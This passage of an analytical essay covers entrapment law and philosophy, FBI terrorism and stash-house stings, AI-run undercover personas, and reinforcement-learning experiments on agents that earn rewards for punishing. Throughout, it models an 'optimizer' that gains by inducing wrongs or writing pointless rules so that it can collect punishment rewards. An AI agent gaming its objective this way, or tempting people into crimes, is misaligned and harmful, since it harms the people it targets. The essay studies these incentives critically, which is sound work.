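- whether the offence is hard to detect in other ways, as drug dealing is, because it usually has no victim to report it.

Lord Hoffmann deliberately left the seriousness of the crime out of the factors for judging police conduct, so that a worse crime wouldn't justify worse methods. He also called predisposition irrelevant, sharing Justice Stewart's worry that people with criminal records would otherwise have less protection from entrapment.

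Because the test compares police conduct with ordinary behaviour, officers may be pushy where real buyers are pushy, and Lord Hoffmann accepted that they may need some persistence with a wary dealer. An optimizer would therefore do best where temptation is already strong, and the test doesn't limit how many unexceptional opportunities it can offer there.

Police who act on suspicion of a place can also catch people whom nobody suspected. Lord Hoffmann considered the example of police leaving a decoy where thefts are common. He said that if somebody who had never thought of stealing before takes it, that is "their hard luck".

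In later cases, the outcome has depended heavily on the details. In *Regina v Moon* (2004), a female officer pretended to be in withdrawal and badgered an addict for heroin, much as Kalchinian had done to Sherman, until the addict supplied one small deal. The appeal judges held that the trial should not have gone ahead, and despite Lord Hoffmann's remark they counted the addict's lack of predisposition in her favour.

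Mia Moore was less fortunate in the Court of Appeal case *R v Moore* (2013). Undercover officers had settled in a part of London troubled by drugs and guns, posing as criminals who sold cheap goods. Moore was not one of their targets, but after she had bought £62 worth of cigarettes and sparkling wine from them, one asked her whether anyone nearby had cocaine. She answered at once that she could get it by the ounce. Over the next six months she helped them buy eight ounces, some of it from her father.

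The defendant's lawyers argued that she had been groomed with cheap goods. The trial judge accepted that she had never been involved in selling drugs before, but the appeal judges upheld her conviction and her sentence of four years and eight months. Her crimes may well have been induced wrongs, but the officer's question was one that a buyer would ordinarily ask, and the English test mainly concerns what officers do.

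### Suspicion before the offer

The Lords took up *Looseley* partly because of the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998). Two undercover officers had pressed a cannabis user to lead them to a heroin supplier, and through him they met Teixeira de Castro. They asked for 20 grams of heroin, which he got from somebody else, and he had no more on him than they had ordered. The officers had no good reason to suspect him, and no judge was supervising them. The court held that they had not confined themselves to investigating "in an essentially passive manner", and so he had been denied a fair trial from the start.

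Read literally, that would rule out most undercover purchases, since a buyer has to ask. Lord Hoffmann instead treated passivity as one consideration among several. In 2018 a man convicted of preparing a terrorist attack argued that later European judgments required a fundamentally different approach from *Looseley*, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R v Mack* (1988) recognizes two kinds of entrapment, either of which is enough for a stay. In the first, officials offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime without reasonably suspecting that person of criminal activity or conducting a genuine inquiry. In the second, they have such grounds but go beyond offering an opportunity and induce the crime.

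The court has since applied this to telephones and websites. In *R v Ahmad* (2020), police had received tips that certain phone numbers belonged to drug dealers, and they called to place orders. The court held, by five votes to four, that a tip alone does not justify an offer to buy. Officers must first find some confirmation of the tip, which they can do during the call. Javid Ahmad asked the officer what he needed before the officer requested any drugs, so his conviction stood. Landon Williams had said nothing to support the tip when the officer asked him for drugs, so he received a stay.

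In *R v Ramelson* (2022), police posed as young escorts in online advertisements. When men replied and agreed to meet, the officers revealed that the supposed escorts were under 18. The police did not suspect any particular man, but the court still found a genuine inquiry because the police reasonably suspected that people were using that narrow part of the website to look for minors. The court warned that a police offer in an online space can reach huge numbers of people, so officers have to define the space tightly.

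Requiring suspicion raises *b*, the chance that the target would have committed such a crime anyway. For the theft in the last section, a sting improved matters only if *b* was above about 23 per cent. Reasonable suspicion of a person makes a very low *b* unlikely, though it is not a percentage. Suspicion of a place does so less reliably. Some of the men who answered those advertisements may never have gone looking for anyone under 18.

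### Why a guilty person should go free

*Entrapment and Manipulation* (Haeg, 2022) sets out the moral problem with a case called Drugs. An undercover officer poses as a dealer at a university party and asks a guest to deliver some drugs to a house down the street. The guest says no. The officer insists that he badly needs the sale and is too busy to go himself, and the guest eventually agrees. Other officers arrest him at the house. It seems wrong to punish him, or at least to punish him fully, but he seems as guilty as if the dealer had been real.

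The philosopher Jeffrey Howard doubts that punishing the guest would be wrong. But he thinks it is wrong to make other people more likely to act culpably, so someone who shares his view can condemn the officer and still let a court sentence the guest. Another of Haeg's examples seems to support this. If an undercover officer wrongly drives through a red light and another driver copies him, the other driver can hardly complain about being fined. But this position leaves an optimizer's whole reward in place, because every induced wrong still ends in punishment.

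One reason given for the stay is the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's argument that entrapment is incoherent, because the law forbids an act and an officer who encourages it is in effect telling people to do it. In *What Is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?*, Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022) try to work out what the incoherence is. It can't be a literal contradiction, because an officer can persuade someone to sell drugs without suggesting that it is legal. It also can't be that creating a crime is incompatible with detecting it, because an officer who procures a sale and records it does both.

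One objection to entrapment is that it is incoherent. Preventing crime is part of the function of law enforcement, and nobody can both create a particular crime and prevent it, so an officer who entraps someone works against that function. But creating a small crime may prevent a larger one. Police already let junior gang members get away with minor offences in order to find the boss, and this is not incoherent. Hill and colleagues conclude that the objection covers every case of entrapment only if officers have an absolute duty never to create crimes. That duty would condemn entrapment by itself, so the charge of incoherence adds little.

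The charge of incoherence works better against an officer who entraps people to meet an arrest quota, because he isn't trying to prevent anything. The official with the cash box is such an officer, though Hill and colleagues spend little time on the type because they doubt anyone would defend it. Even he is incoherent only if his job includes preventing crime. If his job were only to punish the guilty, tempting the clerk would be a coherent way to do it.

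Incoherent policing also doesn't explain why a court should refuse to punish. Antony Duff and colleagues, whose view Haeg summarizes, argue that the trial would be incoherent too. A court that convicts the guest condemns conduct that the state has just encouraged through its officers, which undermines the integrity of the trial.

The legal scholar Ho Hock Lai argues that the state lacks standing to condemn a crime it wrongfully instigated. Capes makes the same complaint about Jen and her patient. On Ho's account, the purpose of a stay of proceedings is not to protect the entrapped person or uphold his rights.

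Kim also appeals to *legitimacy*, arguing that a state has the right to punish only if it is committed to preventing crime, and that a state loses this right when it entraps people because it is creating crime. This seems to prove too much. If entrapping one person violates the state's commitment, it is not clear why the state could still punish anybody else. Haeg imagines an ordinary offender who was not entrapped, in a state that has recently entrapped others. That offender may have some complaint about his punishment, but a much weaker one than the guest at the party.

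### Treaty

All of these arguments concern what the state has done to its own authority, so they do not cover Haeg's Treaty case. States A and B agree that each will punish its own citizens when the other convicts them. Without A's knowledge, B entraps a group that includes a citizen of A. State A did not encourage the crime, so it can coherently condemn it, and it has kept its standing and legitimacy. Haeg thinks it would still be wrong for A to punish its citizen.

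A rule that disqualifies only the inducer therefore leaves everyone else free to punish. Two states that both wanted more convictions could each entrap the other's citizens and send them home for punishment. A similar problem arises within one state if a few officers still practise entrapment after the government has done all it can to outlaw it. Haeg doubts that the state as a whole is then responsible for what they did, yet punishing their targets still seems wrong.

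Haeg's own explanation, the *Manipulation Account*, starts from the target's complaint and goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who entraps a target intends the target's punishment and hides that intention.
2. Urging people to do something while hiding that you want it to turn out badly for them is a way of manipulating them.
3. Manipulation of this kind wrongs people even when it leaves them fully responsible for what they do.
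4. When an act is wrong partly because of the outcome it aims at, achieving that outcome makes the wrong worse.
5. So punishing an entrapped person makes the wrong against him worse, and anyone in a position to punish him has a reason not to.

In an example of the second step, John encourages his colleague Linda to accept a job. He gives her only good reasons, but he secretly hopes that she will be unhappy and that he will get a better post she might otherwise have been offered. He manipulates her without lying. If taking the job means Linda abandons somebody who depends on her, John's motives do not make her any less to blame.

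The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Haeg supports this step with a story in which Abby kidnaps Bob and takes his blood, because an enchanted treasure will open only for a blood sacrifice. Haeg thinks that even once Abby has the blood, we still have a reason to keep her from the treasure, because it is worse for Bob if she succeeds in using him.

That seems plausible, but the principle has an awkward consequence, which Haeg acknowledges. If a murderer pushes a man off a bridge so that his body will stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, the principle implies that we have some reason to let the trolley kill the five. Haeg replies that their lives easily outweigh this reason. One could also conclude that no such reason exists, and that Abby should lose the treasure simply because she has no right to profit from a kidnapping. Haeg answers that we should stop Abby even if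 she meant the treasure for an innocent stranger, but people who don't share that intuition will find the account much weaker.

If the account is right, it applies to Treaty, because State A would be completing B's manipulation. It also applies to the honest prosecutor who, on Cohen's view of standing, was still free to punish the clerk.

Its reliance on intention leaves a different gap. Haeg describes an officer, Dirk, who persuades Harry to start a fight with Charlie so that Dirk can arrest Charlie. Another officer arrests both men, Harry and Charlie. Haeg says Dirk did not entrap Harry, because he didn't intend Harry to be punished. An institution could exploit this by giving its officers some other reason to induce crimes, such as gathering intelligence on major suppliers, and then treating the convictions of small dealers as a by-product.

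Haeg would also replace both American tests with a *Prevention Test*. Police could offer someone a criminal opportunity, with the hidden aim of punishing him, only if he is likely to commit a crime at least as serious at a time when police couldn't easily arrest him. Haeg reasons that people who are about to do wrong make themselves liable to some manipulation if it is needed to stop them. A wallet sticking out of an officer's pocket passes the test only in an area full of pickpockets. The test is close to requiring a high *b*, and it would protect people like Pickard, who are willing to commit a crime but unlikely to get the chance.

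### What a stay does to the incentive

The cash-box official scores 3 points for each theft he arranges and punishes. If courts stayed every such case, he would score nothing and have no reason to set up the clerk. But courts miss some cases, and when they do stay one, he loses only the effort of the sting. If that effort is worth 1 point, he still gains on average by arranging thefts as long as courts stay fewer than two-thirds of the cases.

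An optimizer that counts the wrong as a loss is easier to deter. With the values used for pressure on a target (W = 10, P = 6, H = 0 and C = 18), it gains 2 by creating a wrong that is punished and loses 10 if the wrong goes unpunished. If courts stop one case in six, its expected gain is zero. The remedy therefore works better on agents that already take some account of the harm they do than on officials whose score leaves it out.

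In practice, the chance of a stay is probably low. Bronitt expected judges to praise the rule of law and then find that the facts did not call for a stay. Defendants also often can't prove entrapment, because the police may keep informants' identities and details of the operation secret. Hill and colleagues cite an official inspection that counted 1,229 undercover officers and 3,466 authorized operations in England and Wales, but nobody knows how many involved entrapment.

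A lighter sentence, the remedy Lord Fraser favoured, does even less. If courts halve the punishment and C and P both halve as a result, the official still scores 1.5. In *Furcht v Germany* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held, for other reasons, that reducing an entrapped person's sentence isn't a sufficient remedy.

A stay also has to come from someone who does not share the official's objective. A judge who wanted to maximize desert would always let the trial proceed, because the wrong would already have happened, and an official who knew this would keep tempting people. The threat of a stay is credible only if judges follow a rule against such trials or care about something besides desert.

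English courts seldom extend this protection to people entrapped by private citizens. *Regina v Hardwicke and Thwaites* (2000) concerned a journalist who had encouraged a crime for a story. The judges held that entrapment by private citizens undermines trust in the law less than entrapment by the police, and need not lead a court to exclude the evidence. In *R v TL* (2018), members of a vigilante group tipped off the police before confronting a man at his flat. The trial judge stayed the prosecution, but the Court of Appeal overturned the stay.

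A rule limited to agents of the state gives an optimizer a reason to use volunteers. McDaniel's gang held no office, so such a rule would not obviously have stopped them from collecting their rewards. Bronitt mentions a *News of the World* reporter who posed as a wealthy sheikh and told a court that his work had led to 89 convictions.

Haeg thinks the state should sometimes not punish an entrapped person even when a private individual did the entrapping. Suppose James wants his romantic rival, Dylan, out of the way. He calls the police and then talks Dylan, a reformed criminal, into committing an offence just before they arrive. If the offence is minor and has no victim, Haeg thinks the state should not punish Dylan, because punishing him would make the state a tool in James's plan.

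Haeg thinks the state may punish Dylan if he has seriously harmed somebody. By punishing him, the state publicly tells victims that what happened to them was wrong, and a stay denies them this. This objection to a stay applies to a real burglary but not to a typical drug sting, which has no victim.

An exception for crimes with victims would give officials a reason to arrange such crimes. An official who wanted his convictions to stand would do better to have his targets burgle an occupied house than an empty one. Haeg's suggestion that the state may punish people whom undercover agents have radicalized, if they are now dangerous, creates a similar incentive, because the agents would gain by making them more dangerous. Haeg limits the problem by arguing that the duty not to punish is much stronger for a state that did the entrapping itself. Lord Hoffmann avoids the problem by refusing to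 consider the seriousness of the offence, but his approach is worse for the victims.

Punishing the officer who tempts someone into a crime would harm victims less. Hill and colleagues quote the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth on an English Law Commission proposal for a specific crime of entrapment, which an officer would commit by inciting an offence even if he meant to stop it before it was complete. A court could then convict both the officer and the target, and the victim would see the offender held to account. The official with the cash box would lose points for tempting the clerk instead of merely failing to gain any. But prosecutors would have to bring the case against the officer, and they depend on the police for most of their cases.

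## FBI terrorism stings and fictitious drug robberies

Prosecuting an officer for entrapment makes most sense when he acted on his own, but after September 11, 2001, stings became a regular part of the FBI's work against terrorism. *Illusion of Justice* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, describes how the US government loosened its rules on investigations so that agents could look for people who might eventually carry out an attack, and then presented the resulting convictions as a success. Nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen, so outsiders may judge an agency by its number of convictions, even if the agency only wants to prevent attacks.

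### The Newburgh Four

Shahed Hussain, a Pakistani immigrant convicted of fraud in 2003, began helping the government so that he would not be deported, and later became a paid FBI informant. By June 2008 he was attending a mosque in Newburgh, a small city north of New York, where he posed as a rich businessman and looked for Muslims who might be drawn to terrorism. As the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recounts in *United States of America v. Cromitie* (2013), James Cromitie walked up to him in the mosque's car park that month. Cromitie was 42, had several convictions for petty drug offences, and earned less than $14,000 a year working the night shift at Walmart.

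Hussain testified that in this first conversation, which he didn't record, Cromitie said he wanted to die a martyr and to "do something to America". On the FBI's instructions, Hussain then claimed to represent a Pakistani terrorist group. In recorded conversations that autumn, Cromitie said he would like to bomb a bridge or a synagogue and boasted that he had already bombed a police station.

Cromitie did very little about it. Hussain bought him a camera to photograph targets, and Cromitie sold it to a neighbour. When Hussain returned in February 2009 after two months in Pakistan, Cromitie said he had "dropped everything", and Hussain couldn't reach him by phone for the next six weeks.

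During the operation Hussain offered Cromitie $250,000, a barber shop costing $70,000, a BMW and a two-week family holiday in Puerto Rico. He testified that the FBI had told him to "go a little bit harder" on Cromitie. In April 2009 Cromitie, by then out of work, phoned to say that he had to make some money. Hussain reminded him of the $250,000, and Cromitie asked him to come over. At trial Hussain claimed that "$250,000" was a code word for the cost of the operation. The appeal judges thought no reasonable person could believe this.

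Within a month David Williams, Onta Williams and Laguerre Payen had joined as lookouts, for $5,000 each. David Williams helped recruit the other two and bought a pistol. Hussain drove three of the four men to a warehouse in Connecticut to see fake bombs and fake Stinger missiles. On May 20 he drove all four to the Bronx, where Cromitie put the bombs in two cars that the FBI had parked outside synagogues. The plan was to go on to an air base near Newburgh and fire the missiles at military planes, but agents arrested the men in the Bronx. A jury convicted them in October 2010 after eight days of deliberation. Each received 25 years, the minimum sentence for the missile charges.

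### Why the entrapment defence failed

The jury had rejected the defence, so on appeal the men had to show that no reasonable jury could have found them predisposed. Cromitie had never done anything similar and had not agreed readily. The prosecution could therefore succeed only by showing that he had a "design" to commit such crimes before he met Hussain. Two of the three appeal judges held that in a terrorism case a general idea or intention of harming the United States was sufficient, and that Cromitie's recorded statements were enough evidence of one. He had told Hussain, for example, that he had wanted to do something like this since he was seven.

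Chief Judge Jacobs of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed with the majority. He wrote that entrapment is "the very process of mobilizing a generalized idea" that would otherwise have remained an idle thought. He thought that under the majority's definition, almost nobody who talked like Cromitie could be entrapped.

All three judges rejected the other men's entrapment claims because those men had joined within days. But the majority admitted in a footnote that someone who agrees quickly may have long been waiting for the chance or may never have considered such a crime before. They relied on the jury to decide who would also have agreed if a real criminal had asked.

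The majority had a serious argument for the broad definition. People whom Al Qaeda recruits probably don't have a target in mind beforehand. They are angry and receptive, and a recruiter supplies the plan. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, had found that if the government had only watched Cromitie, nothing like the plot would have happened. The majority answered that he could still have been willing to join a real recruiter.

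Both could be right, because *b*, the chance that the target would have offended anyway, is here the chance that a real recruiter would have found him multiplied by the chance that he would then have agreed. If these were 1 per cent and 80 per cent, *b* would be 0.8 per cent. The majority's test measures only willingness. The positional requirement that Posner added in *Hollingsworth* would also have made the jury ask whether any real terrorist would have approached Cromitie, or kept him on after meeting him.

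### The release orders

McMahon (2023), in *United States v. Williams*, ordered the release of Payen, David Williams and Onta Williams, who by July 2023 had been in custody for 14 years. She could not reconsider whether the FBI had entrapped them, but she could shorten their sentences for "extraordinary and compelling" reasons. She found such a reason in how the government had arranged the sentences.

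According to McMahon, the FBI added the missiles to the plot to ensure that the men would get at least 25 years. Documents from the case showed that agents and prosecutors knew how the missiles would affect the sentence when they set up the sting. The trip to Connecticut had a similar purpose, since crossing a state line made the Bronx plot a federal crime. Hussain needed Cromitie to find other people because nobody can be guilty of conspiring only with a government informant. McMahon called the men's agreement to take part "heinous", but was certain that they could not have devised a crime involving missiles themselves. She also considered harsh prison conditions during the pandemic, Payen's schizophrenia and the other two men's efforts to reform.

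Cromitie applied separately, and McMahon (2024), in *United States of America v. James Cromitie*, ordered his release too. The government had objected that he was involved for much longer than the others, had recruited them and had made antisemitic remarks. McMahon replied that Cromitie had broken no law during the extra months and had spent many of them hiding from Hussain, who had used the same antisemitic language.

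It is less clear how much time the missiles added. McMahon wrote in 2024 that 15 years was near the most she would have imposed if the law had let her choose. At the 2011 sentencing, she said 25 years was probably more than necessary. But according to the appeals court, she also told Cromitie then that she had "no mind" to give him less than 25, and she had calculated that the sentencing guidelines would have allowed life for the synagogue plot alone.

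The orders came too late to affect the incentive, because the convictions still stand and the agents had already benefited from them for more than a decade. McMahon noted that, as far as she could tell, the government had not run another operation like this one since the trial, which suggests that a judge's public criticism had more effect than the entrapment defence.

### Choosing the amount of imaginary drugs

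In a *stash-house sting*, an agent or informant makes up a house where dealers keep drugs and proposes that the target rob it. The target finds a crew, and agents arrest them before the robbery. Although the drugs don't exist, they are guilty of conspiring to steal and sell whatever amount they believed was there. Because federal drug sentences depend heavily on quantity, the agent who makes up the story also chooses the minimum sentence. Leslie Mayfield, whose conviction the Seventh Circuit overturned, was the target of one of these stings.

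The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut imposed a ten-year mandatory minimum in an ordinary case of conspiring to distribute a kilogram or more of heroin. The minimum is five years from 100 grams, and there is none below that. For a crew of four with no serious earlier convictions, and leaving aside any charges for guns, the agent's choice has these effects:

| Heroin the agent describes | Minimum for each robber | Minimum for the crew |
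|---|---|---|
| 50 grams | None | None |
| 500 grams | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1 kilogram | 10 years | 40 years |

The agent can add 20 years to the total by saying "a kilo" instead of "half a kilo", even if the crew makes the same plans, brings the same guns and meets in the same car park.

An optimizer with an accurate desert term would usually have no reason to inflate the amount of fictitious drugs to get a longer sentence. Suppose a robber deserves five years in prison, and his well-being starts at 0 and falls by 2 with each year served. On the desert curve used for Campbell's argument, 5 − |x + 10|, a five-year sentence puts him at −10, which has a value of 5, and a ten-year sentence puts him at −20, which has a value of −5. Raising the amount enough to double his sentence therefore turns a gain into a loss, unless planning to steal a kilogram really makes him twice as guilty. An agency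 that measured its success in years of prison would count the ten-year sentence as twice as good.

A larger stash of imaginary heroin makes the target of a fictitious robbery more likely to agree and also lengthens his sentence. A large inducement normally helps a defendant who pleads entrapment, but here it also counts against him at sentencing. Inventing a larger stash costs the agency nothing, whereas an agent who offers a larger bribe has to find the money.

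Courts disliked these stings but mostly thought they had to allow them. The appeal judges in Cromitie's case said the government "did nothing improper" by testing how far the men would go. In a 2012 stash-house case that McMahon quotes, Posner called stings "a disreputable tactic" that police use to "jack up" sentences. McMahon also describes the case of a man named Conley. In 2021 his judge granted him early release because his sentence had depended on the amount of drugs that the government "arbitrarily decided" was in a fake house. Another Illinois judge wrote in 2022 that prosecutors no longer brought charges over fictitious cocaine and had disavowed the practice.

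According to the decision in Conley's case, most targets of these stings were poor and belonged to racial minorities. That is a reason to suspect that agents chose targets unfairly, but it doesn't show how many of the targets would have committed a robbery anyway. Agents who picked a man because of his race could still happen to find an active robber, and agents who used fair criteria could ruin someone who had given up crime. To estimate *b* from records of the targets, researchers would need to know what similar people did when no agent approached them.

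### Counting signs of entrapment

Most evidence about terrorism stings also comes from individual cases. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015), Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk tried to examine every case. They built a database of 580 terrorism prosecutions since September 2001 and checked the 317 that involved an informant for twenty signs of possible entrapment. The signs were widespread, and cases about a specific plot to commit an attack had significantly more of them than other cases.

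Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk also estimated that about 9 per cent of all the jihadi prosecutions, and 5 per cent of those with informants, had probably stopped a genuine threat. A journalist had earlier put the share of real terrorism cases at 1 per cent.

This is the best available evidence that Newburgh wasn't an isolated case, but a sign of entrapment is only a reason for suspicion. Some of the signs rest on allegations that defendants have a strong incentive to make. The higher numbers in plot cases might mean that informants invent most plots, or just that long operations give informants more time to do something questionable. The estimates of 5 and 9 per cent depend on judging what would have happened without the sting, which juries also find hard.

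The database also leaves out everyone who turned an informant down. If informants approached 320 people and nearly all of them agreed to take part, the FBI was very good at either finding terrorists or persuading people. If they approached 30,000, the ones who agreed were unusual, though they might still not have committed a crime if nobody had asked. Prosecution records don't show which of these happened.

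Human Rights Watch studied fewer cases in more depth, examining 27 prosecutions with 77 defendants and carrying out more than 215 interviews. It also analysed the convictions and sentences in 494 cases from a Justice Department list. It found that informants had sometimes chosen people who were mentally ill or very poor. An FBI agent told the father of one target, Rezwan Ferdaus, that his son "obviously" had mental health problems. The FBI went on supplying Ferdaus with fake weapons for a planned attack on the Pentagon and the Capitol, and he received a 17-year prison sentence.

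Human Rights Watch chose its cases to cover different years, regions and kinds of investigation, and warns that they aren't a representative sample. The cases show that agents sometimes continued after seeing signs that a target was vulnerable, but not how often. We also can't infer *b* from a target's vulnerability, because a lonely, unstable young man who is easy for an informant to persuade may be just as easy for a real recruiter to persuade.

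A separate count by the journalist Trevor Aaronson more directly measures who started the plot. BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* reports that 49 of 158 defendants charged after FBI stings (31 per cent) were caught in plots that an FBI-controlled provocateur had instigated. The figure is not an estimate of how many wrongs the FBI induced, because informants may also have encouraged defendants who had made the first suggestion themselves, and some of the 49 might have joined somebody else's plot if the FBI had not started one.

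### The case for the stings

The main argument for terrorism stings is that waiting is too dangerous. If the FBI leaves an angry man alone until he finds a real bomb-maker, it may learn of the plot too late. The appeal judges in Cromitie's case wrote that the people at the synagogues and the air base were "fortunate" that the person who approached him worked for the government.

This argument doesn't need a high *b*, because H is so large. Suppose that for an attack W = 50 and H = 1,950, and that for a harmless sting W = 50, P = 40 and C = 50. A sting then causes a loss of 40 and prevents an expected loss of 2,000*b*, so it does more good than harm whenever *b* is above 2 per cent. The threshold was 23 per cent for the theft in the section on *Jacobson*. These values are invented, but with any plausible values the threshold would be much lower for a mass killing than for a theft.

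A defender could therefore accept Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk's figure of 5 per cent and still support the programme. With these values, 100 stings that prevented five attacks would gain 10,000 and cost 4,000. But the 95 stings on people who weren't a threat account for 3,800 of that cost and none of the gain. They are justified only if agents have no better way to identify the five. In Cromitie's case, agents had eleven months to notice that he avoided the informant, sold the camera and came back when he needed money.

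Stings also have to do better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk recommend watching suspects without prompting them. Surveillance might miss someone who acts suddenly, and following people for years takes a lot of staff, but it doesn't create offences. Human Rights Watch adds that fear of informants has made some American Muslims less willing to talk to the police, who rely on them for warnings. If the FBI loses even a few good tips as a result, that offsets part of the gain from stings.

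Defenders can also point out that juries, which hear all the evidence, nearly always reject the entrapment defence. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2014 that the defence had never succeeded in a federal terrorism case. *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris 2020) shows that this is not quite true, because entrapment claims have contributed to some full or partial acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences, and prosecutors have dropped charges to avoid losing a retrial. Still, Norris (2019) counts only a few cases in which the defence influenced an acquittal.

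I don't think we can learn much about *b* from these verdicts. The jury in Cromitie's case could convict him for being willing, no matter how unlikely he was to meet a real terrorist. The jurors had also seen film of him putting what he thought was a bomb outside a synagogue. A juror might reasonably want him in prison and still believe he would never have done it without Hussain.

### When a sting adds offences

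McAdams, who defended Posner's positional requirement, has analysed entrapment in economic terms. From that point of view, a sting should be judged by how it changes the total number of offences. A sting on an active robber can reduce that number because he spends his time on a fake robbery instead of a real one and then goes to prison. Other robbers may also hear about it and become more wary of new partners, which makes real robberies harder to organize. A sting on somebody who would never have robbed anyone prevents no robberies by that person and adds a conspiracy.

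The amount of money agents offer strongly affects which of these people a sting catches. If agents offer about what a real criminal would, the people who accept are mostly those who would accept a real offer. A higher offer also attracts people who have been turning real offers down. Hussain offered Cromitie about 18 times his yearly pay. It is hard to imagine a real terrorist group offering that much.

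Suppose agents invite 1,000 people to join a robbery. Twenty of the 1,000 are active robbers. The agents could make an ordinary offer or a very generous one:

| Offer | Active robbers who accept | Others who accept | Total arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 30 |
| Generous | 14 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 112 |

The generous offer produces 82 more arrests, but only four of them are of active robbers. A police chief who counted arrests would think the second operation almost four times as successful, though the two would seem nearly the same judging by the number of robberies in the city the following year.

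Even with the ordinary offer, agents catch two people who aren't robbers for every robber, unless they approach only people they have good reason to suspect. Until recently, they had a practical reason to be selective, because each approach took an officer's or informant's time.

### Software that plays the undercover officer

Suppose an agency, like the cash-box official, values each conviction at 3 points, and each approach takes staff time worth 1 point. With the ordinary offer, approaching an active robber brings in 1.5 points on average, so it is worth doing. Approaching one of the others brings in about 0.06 points, so the agency leaves them alone, even if it doesn't care whether they are innocent. But if software reduces the staff time for each approach to 0.01 points, all 1,000 people are worth approaching. Convictions rise from 10 to 30, and the additional 20 are all of people who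 weren't robbing anyone.

American police have begun to buy such software. In 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* used public records to describe Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. Overwatch gives police AI-run personas that talk to suspects online and by text message. Police near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

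Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* explains that Overwatch first scans social media for possible suspects, then approaches them under a persona, such as a 14-year-old boy, a pimp or a protester. Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract, according to Liberty Nation, which relies on reporting by *Wired*. The contract covers round-the-clock monitoring and up to 50 personas, and a state grant for preventing human trafficking paid for it. If the county uses all 50, each costs $7,200, far less than an officer's salary, and a program can presumably carry on many conversations at once.

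As of summer 2024, 404 Media knew of no arrests that had resulted from Overwatch. So there is no evidence yet that it has led to a trafficker's capture or induced anyone to commit a crime. Gathering intelligence is not entrapment unless police use a persona to get someone to commit an offence, for instance by asking for drugs, and intend to hold that person to account for it.

The list of targets is also worrying because it includes protesters. Protesting is legal, and very few protesters are planning a serious crime. A persona posing as a child on a website where men look for children is at least searching where *b* is fairly high. One that befriended thousands of protesters and hinted at violence would mostly meet people like the 980, but even if only one in a thousand responded, the police would have some arrests to report.

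Software could also make stings easier to check. Hussain's first conversation with Cromitie went unrecorded, and nobody knows how many other people he sounded out at the mosque. A program can keep every message, including those to people who refused or never replied. If police had to keep these records and give them to the defence, a court could see how many people received the same offer, how many turned it down, and how hard the persona pressed the defendant before he agreed.

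## Counterfactual baselines in the objectives of artificial agents

A court can use a log of messages to judge a sting afterwards, but whoever writes the software's objective could try to ensure that the software never gains by tempting people. Researchers have proposed several ways to stop an artificial agent from benefiting from changes it caused itself. They were mostly thinking of problems such as an agent breaking a vase or disabling its off switch, so applying their methods to punishment takes some inference.

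### Agents that earn points by punishing

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid and collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. Eating it had no effect for 100 time steps, after which every berry was worth only 1 point to that agent.

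In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour on the other agents' screens, which marked it as punishable. Any agent could fire a punishing beam. The shooter lost 20 points and the agent it hit lost 35. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. This reward did not depend on why the target had eaten the berry, so these agents had something like the cash-box official's objective in addition to a reward for eating.

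The agents first learned not to shoot unmarked targets, then got better at hitting marked ones. Once punishment was common, they ate fewer taboo berries. Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with an additional "silly rule" against a harmless berry avoided the poison better than groups with only the useful taboo, and in the middle of training they also earned more in total. Köster and colleagues think the extra rule gave them more practice at punishing. A follow-up, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), also reports that pointless rules help agents learn to enforce and obey rules.

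Under a silly rule, an agent earns 15 points for punishing another that ate a harmless berry, although the group as a whole loses 20. An optimizer that could write the rules could collect such rewards without having to tempt anybody, by forbidding something people already do. In this experiment the researchers wrote the rules, and the agents could only move, turn and fire. An agent might have eaten all the permitted berries near a rival to leave only taboo ones, but the berries grew back quickly, and Köster and colleagues do not report this behavior.

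*Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (Sobkowicz, 2003) had earlier simulated bounties with much simpler agents. Each of the 2,000 agents had a level of boldness, which determined how often it broke a norm for profit, and a level of vengefulness, which determined how often it caught neighbours who did. Enforcers shared part of the fine. The most successful agents multiplied and replaced the least successful. Unless the bounties were very small, agents both broke and enforced the norm more often as breaking it became more profitable. Sobkowicz concluded that being a thief and a policeman at once was most profitable, as Jonathan Wild had been in London. But these agents could not tempt their neighbours either.

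Newer experiments use language models as the agents. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), eight agents split restaurant bills and could punish anyone who ordered an expensive meal, but they lost points for punishing and received nothing in return. But punishing can benefit an agent even without a bounty. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8 per cent of agents punished another player's selfishness when others could see them do it, and 48.9 per cent when nobody could, a difference the study attributes to concern for reputation.

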